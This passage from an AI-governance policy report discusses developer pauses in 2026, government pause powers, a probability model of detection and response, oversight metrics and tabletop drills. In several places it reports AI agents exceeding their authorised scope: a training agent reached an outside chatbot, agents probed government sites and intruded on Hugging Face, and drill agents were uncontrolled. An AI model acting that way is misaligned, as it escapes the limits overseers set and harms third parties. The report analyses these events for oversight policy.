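Companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

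OpenAI went further in September, after the agent in training reached the outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release, planned for October, of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

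These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes put safety before speed. The September pause was broader than most officials would have dared to order, and an official would have needed days to learn what OpenAI's staff already knew. A public order would probably not have made the pause faster or broader.

News reports give different reasons for the September pause. Press Trust of India traced it to the training run of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. An authority ordering the pause would have had to state its grounds, and other developers could then have checked whether they had the same problem.

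A public order would also have given someone outside the company a say in when work resumed, because OpenAI would have had to show an inspector that its new safeguards worked. Instead, OpenAI said it would restart once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it was evidently confident enough about GPT-6.2 Astra to release it by mid-November. Inspectors could also have checked that work had really stopped during the pause, which outsiders otherwise had to take on trust.

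Competition is another reason to let authorities order pauses. A company that pauses alone loses time to its rivals, and it can change its policy when the disadvantage becomes too great. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). A regulator could require every developer running a similar test to stop until it had checked for the same flaw, so that the company that reported the flaw would not be the only one delayed.

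The EU can do some of this without ordering a pause. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission make them binding. OpenAI could have written its own terms in September, including what it would stop and what it would fix before restarting. The Commission could then have fined it if it broke them. This would work only if the AI Act covers the risk and the company is willing to make an offer, but a company that has already announced a pause would find it awkward to refuse.

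## Testing whether the whole regime would work

A government could build all four tools and still fail to prevent a disaster, because a warning can get lost at any step between detection and action. Anyone judging a regime needs to know how often a warning would get through every step, and at which step it would most often get lost.

### From detection to action

Suppose a serious hazard arises at a frontier developer, and government tests catch it with probability 0.4, company reports with probability 0.5 and insiders with probability 0.3. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the three channels work independently, they all miss the hazard with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, so at least one catches it with probability 0.79.

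Suppose also that officials interpret the finding correctly and in time with probability 0.6, and that effective action follows with probability 0.5. The chance that the regime deals with the hazard is then

0.79 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Together, the channels catch almost four in five hazards, but fewer than one in four leads to effective action. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

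| Assumption | Caught by at least one channel | Interpreted in time | Acted on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| A fourth channel catches half of all hazards | 0.895 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Officials interpret findings better | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Action becomes more reliable | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| In 30 per cent of cases, no channel reaches the people who know | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

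A fourth channel as good as the best existing one would add only three percentage points, because the others already catch most of what it would find. Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.30. On these figures, new money should go to staff who can interpret reports, and political effort to legal powers.

A country at an earlier stage might need to do the opposite. If insiders were its only channel, it would start from 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, and adding company reports would more than double that to 0.20. A reporting portal is also cheap to set up, while an emergency power may take years to get through a legislature.

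The last row of the table drops the assumption that the channels fail independently. If in 30 per cent of cases no channel reaches the people who know, and the channels work as before in the rest, the result falls to 0.17. A fourth channel that missed the same cases would raise it only to 0.19. The July intrusion was arguably a case in which every channel failed, since neither a test at release nor OpenAI's leaders could have warned the government in time, and as far as the public knows no employee did. A new channel would help more if it drew on different people or records, such as contractors, raw logs or the companies that agents attack.

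The real probabilities are unknown mainly because measuring how often a channel works would require counting the hazards that nobody caught. Serious incidents are also rare, and developers replace their models every few months, so last year's rate may not apply to this year's models.

Measuring the overlap between channels partly solves this problem. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose examiners find 20 containment failures in a year, companies report 40, and 10 appear on both lists. The companies reported half of the failures that examiners found, so if they reported half of all failures, there were about 80. The two lists contain 50 different failures, so about 30 appear on neither. But if examiners and companies tend to miss the same failures, the true number is higher, and this method can't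 be used to estimate how much higher.

### Measures that outsiders can check

Nobody can measure the probabilities directly, so a legislature should ask for things that can be counted. The forum post *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* distinguishes "governance inputs" from "governance outcomes", and a good set of measures needs both. Inputs are easier to count but also easier to mistake for success. For example, Winter and Bullock report that two successive British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier laboratories a key performance indicator for UK AISI. Such hiring is sensible, but the figure would be the same even if no company let the recruits test anything.

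| Measure | What to count | Evidence from 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from event to notice | Days from the event to discovery, and from discovery to a report | 9 days to discovery at OpenAI in July; 3 at UK AISI | Companies may date an event late |
| Share of incidents first found by outsiders | Incidents that a victim, customer or researcher noticed first | Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI did | The share also rises when victims become more alert |
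| Reports answered | Share answered by the deadline, and share that led to a question or repair | No figures from the AI Office or New York | Automatic replies count as answers |
| Vacancies | Weeks that senior and technical posts stay empty | CAISI without a permanent director for more than 15 weeks | A full staff may lack the right skills |
| Exercises held | Number held, and share of the resulting fixes completed | Three for senior European officials | Officials may repeat a drill without fixing anything |

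A test should time each stage separately. At UK AISI, ten days passed between the agents' first unauthorised action in July and the public statement, which MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) dates to 4 August. The total doesn't show that discovery was slow, the response was very fast and a week then passed before publication.

The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret alone, because it rises both when models misbehave more and when companies look harder. If reports rise while incidents are discovered sooner and outsiders find a smaller share of them, monitoring is probably improving. If outsiders find a growing share, companies' own monitoring is probably falling behind. An independent audit office should compile the figures, since a technical body has an incentive to overstate its own performance.

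### How to run a drill

Drills can test how well people interpret information and act on it, which real emergencies do too rarely. In a tabletop exercise, a small group talks through a simulated crisis under time pressure. According to *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026), this takes much less effort than a technical exercise on a simulated network and also suits people in less technical jobs.

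The research organisation RAND runs crisis exercises in a format that a government could copy cheaply. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the players, and they respond to a crisis over two turns while notetakers record the discussion. Afterwards the researchers list the information the players sought, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished already existed.

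A drill for the regime in this reference could adapt that format to the events of July:

1. Choose the decision to test, such as whether to stop a developer's evaluations, and write down beforehand what a good response would include.
2. Invite the people who would do the job in a real emergency, including the duty officer, a tester from the technical body, a government lawyer, a minister's deputy and a developer's security chief.
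3. In the first turn, a hosting company reports an attack by AI agents of unknown origin. The players decide whom to call, what to ask and whom to warn.
4. In the second turn, a developer says the agents were its own and that it has stopped them. An anonymous employee writes that some are still running. The players choose between a question, an inspection and a pause.
5. Record when each player learned each fact and which information nobody could get.
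6. Spend the last half hour agreeing on repairs, with a named person and a date for each, and test them in the next drill.

Officials should also test the real channels without warning by sending a marked test report through the portal at night or ringing the emergency contacts. A senior official needs to know about the test so that nobody issues a real order because of it.

Published exercises have exposed gaps similar to those of July 2026. Smith and colleagues' four sessions began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players later learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also said the United States had no detailed response plan, and that officials would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

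Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France tested a different problem, in which criminals used a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that each exercise had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, a rival published the weights of an equally capable model, which removed the officials' leverage over FlowGPT.

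A British study that simulated an AI-driven security incident also recommended severity thresholds for escalation, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). A 2026 report from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series describes seven more games, which simulated a Chinese influence campaign that led to attacks on AI infrastructure. It warns that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

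These findings are based on what players thought they needed, which is weaker evidence than a measured improvement. The players in the seven games included law students, academics and RAND researchers as well as former officials, and everyone in a drill knows that no real company will suffer. Even repeated drills give only rough probabilities. If officials correctly interpreted 6 of 10 test reports, their true accuracy could plausibly be between 26 and 88 per cent. Drills are therefore better for finding specific faults, such as a phone number nobody answers, than for estimating the chance of success.

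A drill is also useful only if somebody acts on its lessons. On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to turn the lessons into a playbook and then test it in a second exercise, which is a good sequence.

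AI companies hold their own drills. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reports on the industry's preparations for a worst case. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios that it does not treat as inevitable. The companies' exercises include how to educate Congress after a major incident, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware). Rehearsing for emergencies is responsible, but if companies are better prepared than legislators, they will have a strong influence on the laws that follow.

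### Objections to building capacity first

That influence is one reason to question Winter and Bullock's strategy of building capacity before making restrictive rules. Most of their measures would improve detection and interpretation, leaving much of the power to act to later laws. Companies have obvious reasons to like this order. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the strategy in *Import AI 456* (2026) as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts, describes how industry influence can produce "regulatory capture", in which policy serves companies at the public's expense. A strategy that gave companies several more years without binding safety duties could have that result.

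Bullock replies that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands rules. He and Winter also argue that people who want strict rules should support the strategy anyway, because it improves on the status quo and sweeping bans have no realistic chance of passing soon.

A policy isn't bad just because companies like it, but companies could point to the new institutions as proof that further rules are unnecessary. A useful test is whether they also accept measures that constrain them, such as testing they can't refuse and findings they can't veto. OpenAI's proposal to let companies release models without penalty whenever CAISI misses a deadline does badly on this test.

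Another objection is that information may pile up unused. Winter and Bullock answer that agencies learn to handle information securely by doing it, and that an agency which starts during a crisis will make worse decisions. Their answer is convincing only if the agency has enough staff to read what it receives. For each kind of report, the law could name an official who must read it and list the decisions it might affect. The agency could then drop any reporting requirement that had prompted no questions in two years, except for reports of rare and severe dangers, where long gaps are normal.

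Capacity is also of little use if officials don't recognise when to act. A reader commenting on Bullock's article called this the harder problem. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought remained after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). That depended on how they defined AGI, so officials with the same facts could disagree about whether it was time to act.

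Winter and Bullock's own argument about delay strengthens this objection. Passing laws can take as long as building institutions, and Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. If a government waits for a clear warning that comes six months before a danger, and a law then takes two years to pass, the law will come 18 months after the danger, however good the government's testers are.

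Their best answer is for legislators to pass conditional rules now. Chatham House similarly recommends emergency powers with pre-defined triggers, and international agreements that diplomats draft in advance. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which are gases used in refrigeration. A full American-led draft was ready years before governments agreed. But adopting such rules means giving up part of the capacity-first position, since legislators must choose the trigger before they know much about the danger. A trigger based on something that has already happened, such as an agent breaking into an outside system, needs less guesswork than one based on a future ability.

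The last major objection is that building government capacity concentrates power in the executive. To guard against this, Winter and Bullock rely partly on oversight by elected officials, including the White House. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They think testing and reporting give a government little to abuse. But the White House interfered with CAISI in 2026 without needing emergency powers, which makes it a poor guardian of a technical body's independence.

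An independent agency may not solve this problem in the United States. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Sending reports to congressional committees and an inspector at the same time as to the executive would be safer, because no single office could suppress them, but more recipients would increase the risk of leaks.

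### Binding standards now, or monitoring by companies

Supporters of binding standards argue that some harms are irreversible, so companies should have to prove their systems safe before a disaster happens. Winter and Bullock reply by citing the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They add that restrictions in democracies may leave AI research to authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

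The EU AI Act provides some support for their view. Lawmakers added its rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but kept a definition of "serious incident" written only for AI systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) also discusses the risk that Europe would regulate without the expertise to enforce its rules. Yet the act let the Commission demand answers from developers within a month of its powers taking effect, while the US government still relied mainly on promises.

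Uncertainty about the future is a good argument against a broad licensing scheme, but legislators don't need a forecast to set narrow standards for failures that have already happened. They could now require developers to isolate agents during hacking tests, keep the logs and run the monitors they already have, and leave broader rules until they know more. They would still have to pay for inspectors who could tell whether a company was complying.

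At the other extreme, libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would have governments enforce existing law and leave most of the rest to voluntary standards. Heavy regulation can do great damage. Winter and Bullock think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. Companies also know their own models best and can stop a test without asking anyone.

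In the illustrative calculation, that advantage could make companies more effective than the government. If a company detected a hazard with probability 0.5, interpreted it correctly with probability 0.8 and acted with probability 0.8, it would succeed 32 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the government. If the two worked independently, at least one would succeed in 48 per cent of cases. The gain from having both would be smaller in practice, because governments get much of their information from companies.

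How likely a company is to act also depends on how much acting would cost it. Legal liability can make carelessness expensive, but victims normally sue after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. Dean Ball has proposed having private regulators compete to supervise AI companies instead, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock point out that both proposals still need a competent government office to oversee the private regulators. A purely voluntary scheme also could not constrain a company that refused to take part.
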